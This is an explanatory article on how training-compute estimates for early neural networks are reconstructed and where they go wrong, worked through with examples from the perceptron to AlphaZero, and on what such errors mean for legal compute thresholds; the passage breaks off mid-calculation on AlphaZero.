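# How reliable are training-compute estimates for early neural networks, and what do their errors mean for compute thresholds in law?

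## What training compute is and where the historical figures come from

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning system. Training means adjusting the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers use training compute as a rough measure of the resources that went into a system, and lawmakers have begun to use it to decide which systems to regulate. The main legal thresholds are 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier AI models.

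A legal duty can therefore depend on training compute, which nobody recorded for most systems in the history of the field. Researchers had little reason to record it before about 2012. Other people estimated today's figures from published papers, in some cases sixty years after the system was trained.

Every early system used far less compute than any legal threshold, so errors in the old figures can't push any of them over one. The figures are still useful because outsiders had to reconstruct them from incomplete documents, and those reconstructions show which missing facts cause which errors. A regulator checking a declared figure (the training compute a developer reports to an authority) may lack some of the same facts.

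### The units, with a small network as the example

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. For old systems, the count can also include operations on whole numbers (integers). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page in the documentation of the largest public database of these figures, gives integer operations for older models where those were relevant.

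A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 connections, because each input connects to each hidden unit and each hidden unit connects to the output. Each connection has its own weight. To produce an output, the computer multiplies the incoming number by the weight for each connection and adds the product to a running total. This pair of steps, called a multiply-add, counts as two FLOP here. Some papers and measuring software count it as one, and a reader who misses the difference gets a total that is wrong by a factor of two.

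A forward pass computes the network's output for one example. Leaving aside a few minor steps, it takes 8 multiply-adds, or 16 FLOP. A backward pass then calculates how to change each weight to bring the output closer to the right answer. This takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer needs two calculations, one for the effect of its weights on the error and one for the effect of its inputs, and that each is about as large as that layer's forward pass. For the small network, the backward pass adds 32 FLOP, bringing the total to 48 FLOP per example.

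Suppose there are 100 training examples. One pass through all of them is called an epoch (not to be confused with the research group Epoch AI) and takes 4,800 FLOP. Ten epochs take 48,000 FLOP.

A training run is one execution of this procedure, from untrained weights to a finished system. Researchers usually do several runs with different settings and keep the best result. If the small network took twenty runs of equal length, the computer performed 960,000 FLOP in total, but most datasets would list 48,000. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, record only the final run, because papers often leave out the others. Historical figures therefore usually understate the computing a project needed.

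When developers train a system in stages, its training compute also depends on which stages count. Epoch AI's *Records*, which lists the database's fields, defines training compute as the sum of the compute for pretraining (the long first stage on general data) and fine-tuning (shorter training for a purpose), although fine-tuning also has its own field. This question arises for the models that the laws cover, but rarely for early systems, since few of them had such stages.

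FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Training the small network takes 48,000 FLOP on any machine. A machine sustaining 1,000 FLOP/s would finish in 48 seconds, and one sustaining a million would finish in about a twentieth of a second. Epoch AI compares processor time to days of travel, which give no distance unless one also knows whether the traveller walked, rode or drove.

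Training compute for large systems is sometimes given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) rounds this to 10^20 and compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. The unit is awkward for early work, since the small network comes to about 5.6 × 10^-16 petaflop/s-days.

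### Why errors come as factors

The total of 48,000 FLOP comes from multiplying the operations per example by the number of examples and the number of epochs, so an error in any of these changes the total by the same factor. If the paper on the small network had not reported its 10 epochs and someone had guessed 30, the estimate would be 144,000 FLOP, three times too high. A guess of about 3.3 epochs would give about 16,000 FLOP, a third of the true figure.

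An estimate has a factor-of-*k* error if it may be up to *k* times too high or too low. With a factor-of-3 error, the true figure behind an estimate of 48,000 operations could be as high as 144,000. A "plus or minus" margin works badly here, because a margin wide enough to include 144,000 would be 96,000, which would also allow a negative number of operations.

Errors multiply, and sometimes they offset one another, so an estimate can be close to the true value even when two of its inputs are badly wrong. For example, someone who guessed 30 epochs and counted each multiply-add as one FLOP would get 72,000, only one and a half times the true value.

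Charts of training compute use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the value by ten. A factor of 3 takes up about half a step, whether at 48,000 FLOP or at 10^25 FLOP. The figures in Epoch AI's table run from 40 FLOP for a machine of 1950 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. On an ordinary scale tall enough for Grok 4, every twentieth-century system would appear to be at zero. But a threefold error looks tiny on a chart that spans 25 orders of magnitude. Such an error matters little when studying a seventy-year trend, but it may determine which side of a fixed threshold a model falls on.

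### Who collected the estimates

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published the first widely used collection of training-compute estimates in May 2018. They wanted to measure at least one input to AI progress, and argued that compute is "unusually quantifiable" while new algorithms and data are hard to track. They also had policy in mind, because they thought the chance of rapid growth in capabilities was a reason to start work on safety and misuse at once.

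Their chart shows 15 systems. The earliest is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that many people consider the start of modern deep learning, and the latest are the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from 2017. To be included, a result had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough information for an estimate. The last condition excluded the worst-documented systems, which matters when judging the reliability of estimates from this collection.

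Amodei and Hernandez worked from the published papers. They counted operations from the network's design where they could and otherwise used hardware and training time. In most cases, OpenAI also confirmed the details with the researchers who had built the system. Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also of OpenAI, carried the series back to 1959 in an addendum. They added about ten older results, among them:

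- the perceptron, an early trainable network for recognising patterns
- NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text
- ALVINN, which learned to steer a vehicle
- TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon
- LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits.

OpenAI left out expert systems, the rule-based programs that drew much of the investment in those early decades, because its series tracks training compute. Where possible, it rebuilt the old models in code and had a program count the operations. But many of the papers omitted details of the computers, and OpenAI aimed only at the right order of magnitude for these points. Training compute in the older results doubled roughly every two years, about the pace at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law.

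In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues compiled a much larger dataset of 123 systems, which they called milestones. The six researchers, from several universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped that a longer and denser record would improve forecasts of machine learning. They drew on literature reviews, historical accounts, heavily cited conference papers, earlier datasets and suggestions from individuals. Each system had to learn, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance.

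The researchers who compiled the dataset included their reasoning for each estimate so that anyone can check it. They also warned that the data were biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes. Only 19 of the systems in their trend lines date from before 2010. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of their paper, explains that they often had to guess from the year of publication which graphics processor a team had used, when they could not find out from the team or its paper.

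That dataset became the database of Epoch AI, a research group that has kept adding to it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes the database's purpose as research on trends in the history and future of artificial intelligence. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025 and has covered every recorded model since. By 24 November 2026 the database held over 3,700 models from 1950 onwards, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, though a large share of them have no compute figure.

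Epoch AI finds new models by monitoring papers, press releases and news, and by running an automated search every week. Its *Inclusion* documentation reports that the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years in June 2026. It explains that the early entries come mostly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. The early entries therefore reflect which models later authors thought were worth remembering.

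The database also has a field for the source of each figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes part of the data, uses this field to separate figures that developers reported from figures that Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI may base an estimate on the network's design, the hardware and training time, the cost of training or, for some recent models whose developers disclose little, test scores.

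These collections are not independent. Sevilla and colleagues followed the methods OpenAI set out in 2018, and Epoch AI's database grew out of their collection. Two collections may give the same value because one reused the other's inputs or made the same assumption, so their agreement is weak evidence that the value is right.

The figures also change. Visual Capitalist, a publisher of data graphics, listed 81 billion FLOP for the 1987 network NETtalk in a history of AI computation. Epoch AI now lists 28 billion, about a third as much, probably because someone revised the estimate.

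### What "early" means, and the scale from 1950 to AlexNet

"Early" here mainly means 1950 to 2012. Systems from 2012 to 2018 serve as test cases because their papers more often describe the hardware. The AlexNet paper, for example, names the two graphics processors used and gives a training time of five to six days. One can estimate the compute from the hardware and training time, estimate it again from the network's design, and compare the results. This is seldom possible for older systems.

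The values below come from Epoch AI's table. The last column gives the distance to the lower of the two legal thresholds.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | 40 | 23.4 |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | 6.9 × 10^5 | 19.2 |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 16.6 |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 14.6 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 12.6 |
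| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 7.3 |

The first row is for Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built at Bell Laboratories. It learned its way through a maze using electrical relays. It did no floating-point arithmetic, so the figure of 40 FLOP is someone's conversion of relay switching into operations. A figure several times larger or smaller would also be defensible.

Epoch AI lists the perceptron twice, as the Mark I of 1957 with 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP and as a perceptron of 1960, from the same laboratory, with 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP. The second figure is about a thousand times the first, a gap far wider than the error most estimators would admit for either. Both may be sound, since they belong to separate entries, but anyone who quotes a single number for "the perceptron" has to say which entry it comes from.

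The estimate for AlexNet is better supported. Epoch AI's figure of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP matches the total OpenAI calculated in 2018 from the network's design, and OpenAI's separate calculation from hardware and training time gave about 5 × 10^17. The true figure would have to be about 21 million times the estimate to reach 10^25 FLOP.

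## Counting operations from a network's design

Operation counting estimates training compute from a network's design and the number of examples it processed. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever a paper gives enough detail, because estimates from hardware and training time usually require guessing what fraction of the hardware's peak speed the training used. For many early systems, operation counting is also the only option.

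The method has four steps:

1. Count the connections in the network.
2. Multiply by 2, for one multiplication and one addition per connection. This gives the forward pass.
3. Multiply by 3 to include the backward pass.
4. Multiply by the number of training examples and by the number of epochs.

As a formula:

training compute ≈ connections × 2 × 3 × examples × epochs

For the small network described earlier, this gives 8 × 2 × 3 × 100 × 10 = 48,000 FLOP.

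### Where the 3 comes from

A layer with N inputs and M outputs, in which every input connects to every output, has N × M weights. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the forward pass takes N × M multiply-adds.

The backward pass reaches this layer with M numbers, one per output. Each number gives the change in the network's error if that output rose slightly. The computer uses them for the two calculations mentioned earlier:

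- **The effect of each weight on the error.** For the weight between input i and output j, the computer multiplies input i by output j's number and adds the product to a running total. Over the whole layer that makes N × M multiply-adds.
- **The effect of each input on the error.** The layer below needs this for its own backward pass. For each input, the computer multiplies all M numbers by the matching weights and adds up the products, which again takes N × M multiply-adds.

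The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so one training example takes 3 × N × M multiply-adds in all, or 6 FLOP per connection.

The rule overcounts. The backward pass can skip the calculation for the lowest layer's inputs, because there are no weights below that layer to adjust. In the small network, 6 of the 8 connections are in the lowest layer, so an exact count of the backward pass is 10 multiply-adds instead of 16. The total per example falls from 48 FLOP to 36. The difference is negligible in a network with dozens of layers, but many early networks had only two or three layers of weights, with a large share of the connections in the lowest one.

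### Why parameters can stand in for connections, and when they can't

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights. In a fully connected network, every connection has its own weight, so the number of parameters nearly equals the number of connections. This is also true of most of a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses each weight about once per token. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, with a token counted again each time it is reused.

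The shortcut can be tested on an example in Epoch AI's documentation, the 2017 Transformer, whose design most language models still follow. A layer-by-layer count gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Training processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the total, including the backward pass, is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, with 2.1 × 10^8 parameters, gives about 9.5 × 10^18, roughly 36% more. Nearly all of the excess comes from the embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each word. The computer looks up a row without multiplying, so these 62 million parameters add almost no computation. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18.

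Some models use only part of the network for each token, a design known as mixture-of-experts. For these, Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active parts.

The shortcut of 6 × parameters × examples gives a figure that is much too low for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at many positions across an image. Each weight counts once as a parameter but requires a multiply-add at every position, so a network can have far more connections than parameters.

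Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, similarly reuse their weights over time. For the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, OpenAI counted 98 million multiply-adds per time step and 50 steps for each second of audio. The calculation therefore required the total length of the recordings, which was 12,000 hours, and couldn't have been done from the number of recordings alone.

### The zip-code network of 1989

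*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a small convolutional network that read digits from envelopes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the network in 2022, said that as far as he knew, the original was the earliest practical use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation, the standard procedure for the backward pass.

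Karpathy gives all the numbers the formula needs. The network has 9,760 parameters but takes about 64,000 multiply-adds for a forward pass, so the language-model shortcut would be too low by a factor of 6.6. The calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per forward pass | about 64,000 |
| FLOP per training example (× 2 × 3) | about 384,000 |
| Examples shown in training (7,291 × 23 passes) | 167,693 |
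| Training compute | about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP |

Epoch AI's table lists 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP for this network, about 23 times as much. Training also took 23 passes, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The figure of 167,693 already includes those passes. Someone who mistook it for the size of the training set and multiplied by 23 again would get 1.48 × 10^12, which rounds to the listed value.

This explanation is an inference, because the table gives totals without the calculations behind them. The database contains Epoch AI's notes on how individual figures were reached, and the note for this entry could settle the matter. Other explanations still need to be ruled out.

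Neither the training procedure nor the activation functions comes close to explaining the factor of 23. LeCun and colleagues used a variant of Newton's method, which also needs estimates of second derivatives (how fast the slope of the error changes). Those estimates take about as much computation as another backward pass. Even if training had included them for every example, the total would rise from 6 to about 10 FLOP per connection, a factor of 1.7. The formula also leaves out the roughly 1,000 activation functions, which the network applies to each unit's weighted sum. At a generous 20 operations each, they would add about 15%.

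The training time also supports the lower figure. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, so 6.4 × 10^10 operations would require about 250,000 per second, while 1.5 × 10^12 would require a sustained 5.8 million per second. The lower rate is much more plausible for a 1980s workstation running a simulator written in Lisp.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained another digit reader in the same year as the zip-code network, on the same number of handwritten digits plus 2,549 printed ones. Epoch AI lists 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP for it, or about 18 million FLOP per training image over the whole of training. For the zip-code network, the listed figure works out to 206 million per image and the recalculated figure to 9 million. The comparison supports the recalculated figure, but only weakly, because the two networks had different designs.

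If the inference is right, everything needed for the count had survived, and the error came from combining the numbers incorrectly. Counting also requires much less information than reproducing the work, because it needs only the number of connections, regardless of which units they join. When Karpathy reproduced the network, he could not recover the original images and had to substitute digits from a later collection. He also had to guess how the starting weights were set and how two of the layers were wired together, a detail the 1989 paper deliberately left out. His version made 82 mistakes on the test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

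### LeNet-5 and DQN

The entry for LeNet-5, a larger digit reader from 1998, can be checked in a similar way by working back from the total to the number of connections. Epoch AI lists 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP. The developers made 20 passes through MNIST, which has 60,000 training images according to *Popular DNNs and Datasets* (Emer, Sze and Chen, 2019). Dividing the listed total by 6 × 60,000 × 20 gives about 390,000 connections, six times as many as in the zip-code network, which is plausible for a bigger network reading larger images. If the passes had been counted twice here too, the result would be only about 19,000 connections, fewer than in the smaller network, so this entry doesn't seem to repeat the mistake.

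Training compute less than doubled in the nine years between the zip-code network and LeNet-5 according to the listed figures, but grew more than fortyfold according to the recalculated figure.

DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games from the screen, shows a much smaller discrepancy. OpenAI put its training compute at 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP and Epoch AI lists 2.8 × 10^15. OpenAI published its sum, which starts from an image of 84 × 84 pixels with three channels (three numbers per pixel, as in a colour picture):

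| Layer | Weights | Positions | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 3,072 | 400 | 1.23 million |
| Second convolutional layer | 8,192 | 81 | 0.66 million |
| Fully connected layer | 663,552 | 1 | 0.66 million |

The first layer has under half a percent of the weights but performs nearly half of the roughly 2.56 million multiply-adds.

A program that learns by playing has no fixed set of examples, so OpenAI used 5 million updates of 32 examples each in place of examples × epochs. The full product is 2.45 × 10^15 operations, slightly more than the 2.3 × 10^15 OpenAI reported.

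DQN is usually described as reading the last four greyscale frames of the game, which gives four input channels rather than three. With four channels, the first layer needs 1.64 million multiply-adds and the total becomes 2.85 × 10^15 FLOP. This matches Epoch AI's figure to within rounding, so the extra channel probably explains most of the gap and OpenAI's arithmetic the rest. The total also excludes the forward passes used to choose moves and evaluate the screens that followed. Evaluating the next screen adds one forward pass per example, which increases the total by about a third.

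Epoch AI's documentation leaves out the size of the filter when it counts the operations in a convolutional layer, which matters to anyone repeating the calculation. It gives the forward pass as 2 × H² × W² × C × D / S², where H and W are the image's height and width, C is the number of channels, D the number of filters and S the step between positions. The formula should be roughly 2 × H × W × K² × C × D / S², where K is the filter's width. For DQN's first layer, the documented formula gives about 3.0 × 10^8 FLOP, some 120 times the direct count. Epoch AI can't have used it for DQN, because the total it lists would then be far higher.

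### Systems that the formula doesn't fit

Everything so far assumes a network that learns by backpropagation on a digital computer, but the earliest networks lacked one or both of these features.

ADALINE, built at Stanford in 1960, had a single layer of adjustable weights. After each example, its learning rule changed every weight in proportion to the error. Computing the output took one multiply-add per weight and updating the weights took another, for a total of 4 FLOP per weight per example. The standard estimate of 6 FLOP would be 50% too high. Epoch AI lists 6,600 FLOP for the whole training run, which is about what sixteen weights and a hundred examples would require.

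The perceptron changed its weights only when it gave a wrong answer. If it was wrong on a fraction *e* of the examples, it used at most 2 × (1 + *e*) FLOP per weight on each example, on average. At an error rate of 10%, that is 2.2 FLOP, and the standard formula's estimate would be 2.7 times too high. An exact count requires the number of mistakes made during training, which a paper reporting only the final accuracy doesn't give.

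It is also unclear what to count as an operation. The Mark I perceptron stored its weights as the positions of 512 motor-driven dials, according to *Mark I Perceptron*, a history of the machine. It multiplied using electrical resistance, so it performed no floating-point operations. A FLOP figure for it can only mean the arithmetic a digital computer would need to simulate it. But its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, had already simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer in 1957, before the Mark I existed. Epoch AI's entry gives the machine's name but the simulation's year, so it isn't clear which of them the number describes.

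That may partly explain why the table has two perceptron figures a thousandfold apart: 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP for 1957 and 7.2 × 10^8 for 1960. The table shows no derivation for either, but the 512 dials allow a rough test. One forward pass through 512 weights takes 1,024 FLOP, so if the updates are ignored, the 1957 figure corresponds to about 670 images and the 1960 figure to about 700,000. A few hundred images is reasonable for a machine that turned dials with motors, but hundreds of thousands is not. The 1960 entry must therefore cover something more, perhaps a larger simulated network, a long series of experiments, or the fixed wiring between the machine's light sensors and its adjustable weights. Without the derivations, we can't tell which, and neither figure should be used to correct the other.

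A more ordinary gap is an unreported number of epochs, which the estimator has to guess. Similar networks are an imperfect guide because their training lengths can differ widely. Karpathy trained his copy of the zip-code network for 23 epochs, as in the original, but used 60, 80 and 100 epochs in later variants with more modern techniques or more data. Someone who knew the design but not the number of epochs could easily have been wrong by a factor of three or four.

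### One operation or two

A paper that reports FLOP may count a multiply-add as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts two, to match how chip makers usually state their chips' speed. Comparing a total in multiply-adds with a chip's rated speed would make the chip look half as busy as it was.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis shows how easily multiply-adds and FLOPs get mixed up. It defines FLOPs as "adds and multiplies", which makes two per connection. But it gives AlexNet's forward pass as 0.75 GFLOPS (billion operations) and then multiplies by 2, so the 0.75 billion must be multiply-adds. It does the same for DQN and the image network VGG. OpenAI's totals are unaffected, but a reader who copied the 0.75 billion as a FLOP count would get half the right answer. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and double a count that already includes both operations, which gives twice the right answer.

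Programs that count operations can also miss some of them. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained more than 6,000 small networks to make predictions from tables of data. They report counting two FLOP per multiply-add and twice as much compute for the backward pass as for the forward pass. But the counting tool they first used left out the attention products, in which the network compares parts of its input with one another. The parameter shortcut misses these products too, because they multiply data by data and involve no weights. The researchers had to recalculate the compute of the affected runs with their own formula.

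For a network of the size the researchers studied, with 32 numbers representing each table cell, 16 columns and 800 rows, half of them labelled, their formula implies that attention products make up about 63% of all operations. A tool that ignored them would count only a little over a third of the true total. In the 2017 Transformer, with sentences of about 20 tokens, they make up only a few percent. The significance of the error depends on the length of the input, which can't be determined from the parameter count.

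Comparisons between systems are safer if one person counts them all in the same way. In *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026) estimated the training compute of their own system and four earlier ones that generate images of cells. The earlier systems took between 0.39 and 7.83 exaFLOP (10^18 operations), and their largest model took 118, about 15 times the highest of these. That ratio is the same whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two, but if the two counts used different conventions, the true ratio could be 7.5 or 30. The convention also matters when a count is compared with a fixed number. For example, 6 × 10^24 multiply-adds looks like less than 10^25 operations, but it is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

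## Working back from hardware and training time

Some papers name the computer and the training time but leave out details of the network that operation counting requires. The hardware-time method starts from what the hardware could have done in that time and takes a fraction of it:

training compute ≈ processors × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed the manufacturer gives for one processor. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieved. The formula uses no details of the network, so it applies to any design. However, estimators usually have to guess at least one input.

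### Where the inputs come from

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an OpenAI system from 2020 that generated images pixel by pixel. OpenAI had stated that one large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. A V100-day is one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor (GPU) running for a day, so the figure combines two of the method's inputs, the number of processors and the training time. For example, 250 V100s running for ten days would total 2,500 V100-days.

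| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Processors × seconds | 2,500 × 86,400 = 2.16 × 10^8 | OpenAI's statement |
| Peak FLOP/s | 1.25 × 10^14 | NVIDIA's specification, assuming 16-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | 0.3 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP | product of the above |

The number of processors and the training time usually come from the paper. Authors tend to round the time, but this rarely affects the estimate much. AlexNet took five to six days to train, so using the midpoint gives an error of at most 10%. If a paper doesn't name the processor, Epoch AI may infer it, for example by assuming that Google used that year's generation of its own chips.

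The peak speed is easy to look up once the processor is known. OpenAI used 1.58 trillion FLOP/s for AlexNet's processors in one calculation and 1.54 trillion for the same type in another, a difference that hardly affects the results. The larger uncertainties come from utilisation and the processor's number format, and papers often report neither.

### Utilisation and the 2017 Transformer

A processor reaches its peak speed only while all its arithmetic units are busy. During training they often have to wait for data from memory or from other processors. Even a single GPU falls well short of its peak, and using several can slow each one further. In NVIDIA's tests of a Transformer, eight GPUs together processed 6.9 times as many words per second as one GPU, so each ran at about 86% of the speed it would have reached alone.

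Estimators rely on typical utilization rates, the share of the hardware's peak performance that training achieves. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, based on its own experience. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend 30% for large language models and 40% for other systems, but say they are uncertain which rate is best. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs spread over many processors. For ImageGPT, assuming 50% instead of 30% would raise the estimate from 8.1 × 10^21 to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

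When a paper describes both the network and the hardware, dividing the operation count by what the hardware could have done at peak speed gives the utilisation. OpenAI published estimates for five systems using both methods, counting operations and working back from hardware and training time. Those figures give utilisations from about 24% to about 60%, so assuming 33% for every system is reasonable on average but can be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

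It is also unclear whether one utilisation value suits every period. Epoch AI looked for a trend among the largest models released since 2018 and found weak evidence that utilisation had risen, but it described the data as poor.

The published compute estimate for the 2017 Transformer leaves out utilisation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports training the larger of its two main models for 3.5 days on eight P100s, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, and estimates the training compute at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Dividing that by eight processors and 302,400 seconds gives 9.5 trillion FLOP/s per processor. The P100's peak for 32-bit numbers is 9.3 or 10.6 trillion FLOP/s, depending on the version, so the estimate is correct only if the processors ran at or near full speed for the whole 3.5 days.

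OpenAI's figure is 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. That is almost exactly a third of the paper's figure, which suggests that OpenAI applied its usual 33% utilisation to the same hardware and training time. Epoch AI's operation count of 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP doesn't depend on utilisation. It implies that the P100s ran at 27–31% of their peak, so OpenAI's assumption was close.

The figure in the original paper is therefore about three times too high as a count of operations, although it is a fair measure of the hardware capacity the training occupied. The two outside estimates are better here, even though people who compile such figures might reasonably prefer a number from the developers. Epoch AI's table lists 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is between the two.

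### Number format and MedBERT

A processor's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Using 16 bits instead of 32 makes numbers less precise but lets the processor handle more of them at once. The V100 also has tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of 16-bit numbers together. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in any of these formats, so the format affects an estimate only by changing the speed used to calculate it.

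Epoch AI's example of this problem is MedBERT, a language model for medical records from 2021. It trained for a week on one V100, but its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI says this could change the answer by up to a factor of four. At 30% utilisation, the formula gives the following results:

| Format | V100 peak (FLOP/s) | One week at 30% (FLOP) |
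|---|---|---|
| 16-bit with tensor cores | 1.25 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| 16-bit without tensor cores | 3.1 × 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^18 |
| 32-bit | 1.6 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^18 |

The fourfold difference is the gap between the first two rows. The gap between the first row and the last is eightfold, but this is probably too large, because utilisation also changes with the format. When NVIDIA switched its Transformer on V100s from 32-bit numbers to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit, peak speed rose eightfold but training became only about 4.3 times faster, so utilisation roughly halved. Someone who guesses the wrong format and keeps the same utilisation therefore exaggerates the difference.

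Epoch AI lists 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP for training MedBERT. A calculation assuming 16-bit arithmetic without tensor cores at 50% utilisation gives that total, but so does one assuming 32-bit arithmetic at 100% utilisation. The first set of assumptions is far more plausible, though readers can't tell from the total alone which was used.

The ImageGPT estimate has the same weakness. OpenAI didn't state the number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16-bit because a major company had trained the system in 2020. With 32-bit numbers and the same 30% utilisation, the estimate would fall from 8.1 × 10^21 to about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP.

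### A multiplier in place of a missing fact

Utilisation and number format have known ranges, but a missing training time can be harder to deal with, as OpenAI's estimate for Google's translation system shows. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives the hardware and training time for a version trained on 36 million public pairs of English and French sentences. Training took around six days on 96 K80 GPUs, and refinement took around three more.

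Google's production system used between 100 and 1,000 times as much data. The paper says that Google trained the production models for more steps, but OpenAI had no training time to use for them. It began with the public version:

96 × 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 9 days × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP

OpenAI then scaled this up, assuming that the production system went through its data once, compared with ten times for the public version. With 100 to 1,000 times the data and a tenth of the passes, training would take 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean of those limits, √(10 × 100), or about 32, which is the sensible midpoint here because it is the same factor away from both ends.

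This calculation gives about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, although OpenAI reports 6.9 × 10^21. Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10^21, so it probably repeated OpenAI's calculation, including the multiplier. Even if OpenAI's assumptions about data and passes are right, the multiplier alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

Two other inputs, the training time and the speed per GPU, look too high. Google skipped the refinement stage in its experiments on production data because it had found that refinement barely improved people's ratings of the translations. Scaling up from six days instead of nine reduces the estimate to 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A K80 card contains two GPUs, and 8.5 trillion FLOP/s is roughly the peak for the whole card. If the paper's 96 are individual GPUs, the estimate halves to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the listed figure.

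### Why the method is weaker for older machines

Before GPUs became common, researchers trained networks on ordinary processors (CPUs), and many of their papers don't name the machine. Epoch AI's table doesn't list the number of processors for any system from before 2005. Even a reported training time can be misleading if several users shared the computer, because the time from start to finish then includes time spent running other people's programs.

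Manufacturers also often quoted a machine's speed in instructions per second. An instruction may only move a number or compare two values, and on some machines a single floating-point multiplication took many instructions. The number of instructions is therefore a poor measure of the number of FLOP.

The 1989 zip-code network provides a test of estimating compute from hardware and training time. It trained for three days on a workstation that Sun rated at 10 million instructions per second. Treating each instruction as one FLOP and applying the 17% utilisation that OpenAI assumed for CPUs gives 4.4 × 10^11 FLOP, about seven times the 6.4 × 10^10 obtained by counting operations. By that count, training ran at 2.5% of the rated speed.

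In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a neural language model that, like today's, predicted the next word of a text. They reported that five passes through a collection of Associated Press news took about three weeks on 40 CPUs, or about 73 million processor-seconds. If each CPU had a peak of a billion FLOP/s, a round figure for CPUs of that time, then 17% utilisation gives 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

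Epoch AI lists 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP for this model, about a seventh as much. The CPUs would have had to run at only 2.3% of their assumed peak to match that figure. They may have spent most of their time exchanging data, or Epoch AI's figure may be too low.

Both cases suggest that 17% is too high for older machines, although two cases are too few to establish a better value. OpenAI, founded in 2015, based the percentage on its own experience, and its researchers had little reason to test how efficiently a 1980s workstation or a 2003 cluster trained a neural network.

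### Which processors belong to the training run

Anyone using the formula also has to decide which processors to include. This matters most for programs that generate their own training data, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using its network to evaluate positions. DeepMind then adjusted the network's weights to fit the moves and results of those games.

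*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) to play training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. A separate network was trained for each game, which took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go.

Epoch AI's table lists 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaZero beside a hardware quantity of 5,064, as if the figure covered all the processors. A calculation for the 34 hours of Go suggests otherwise:

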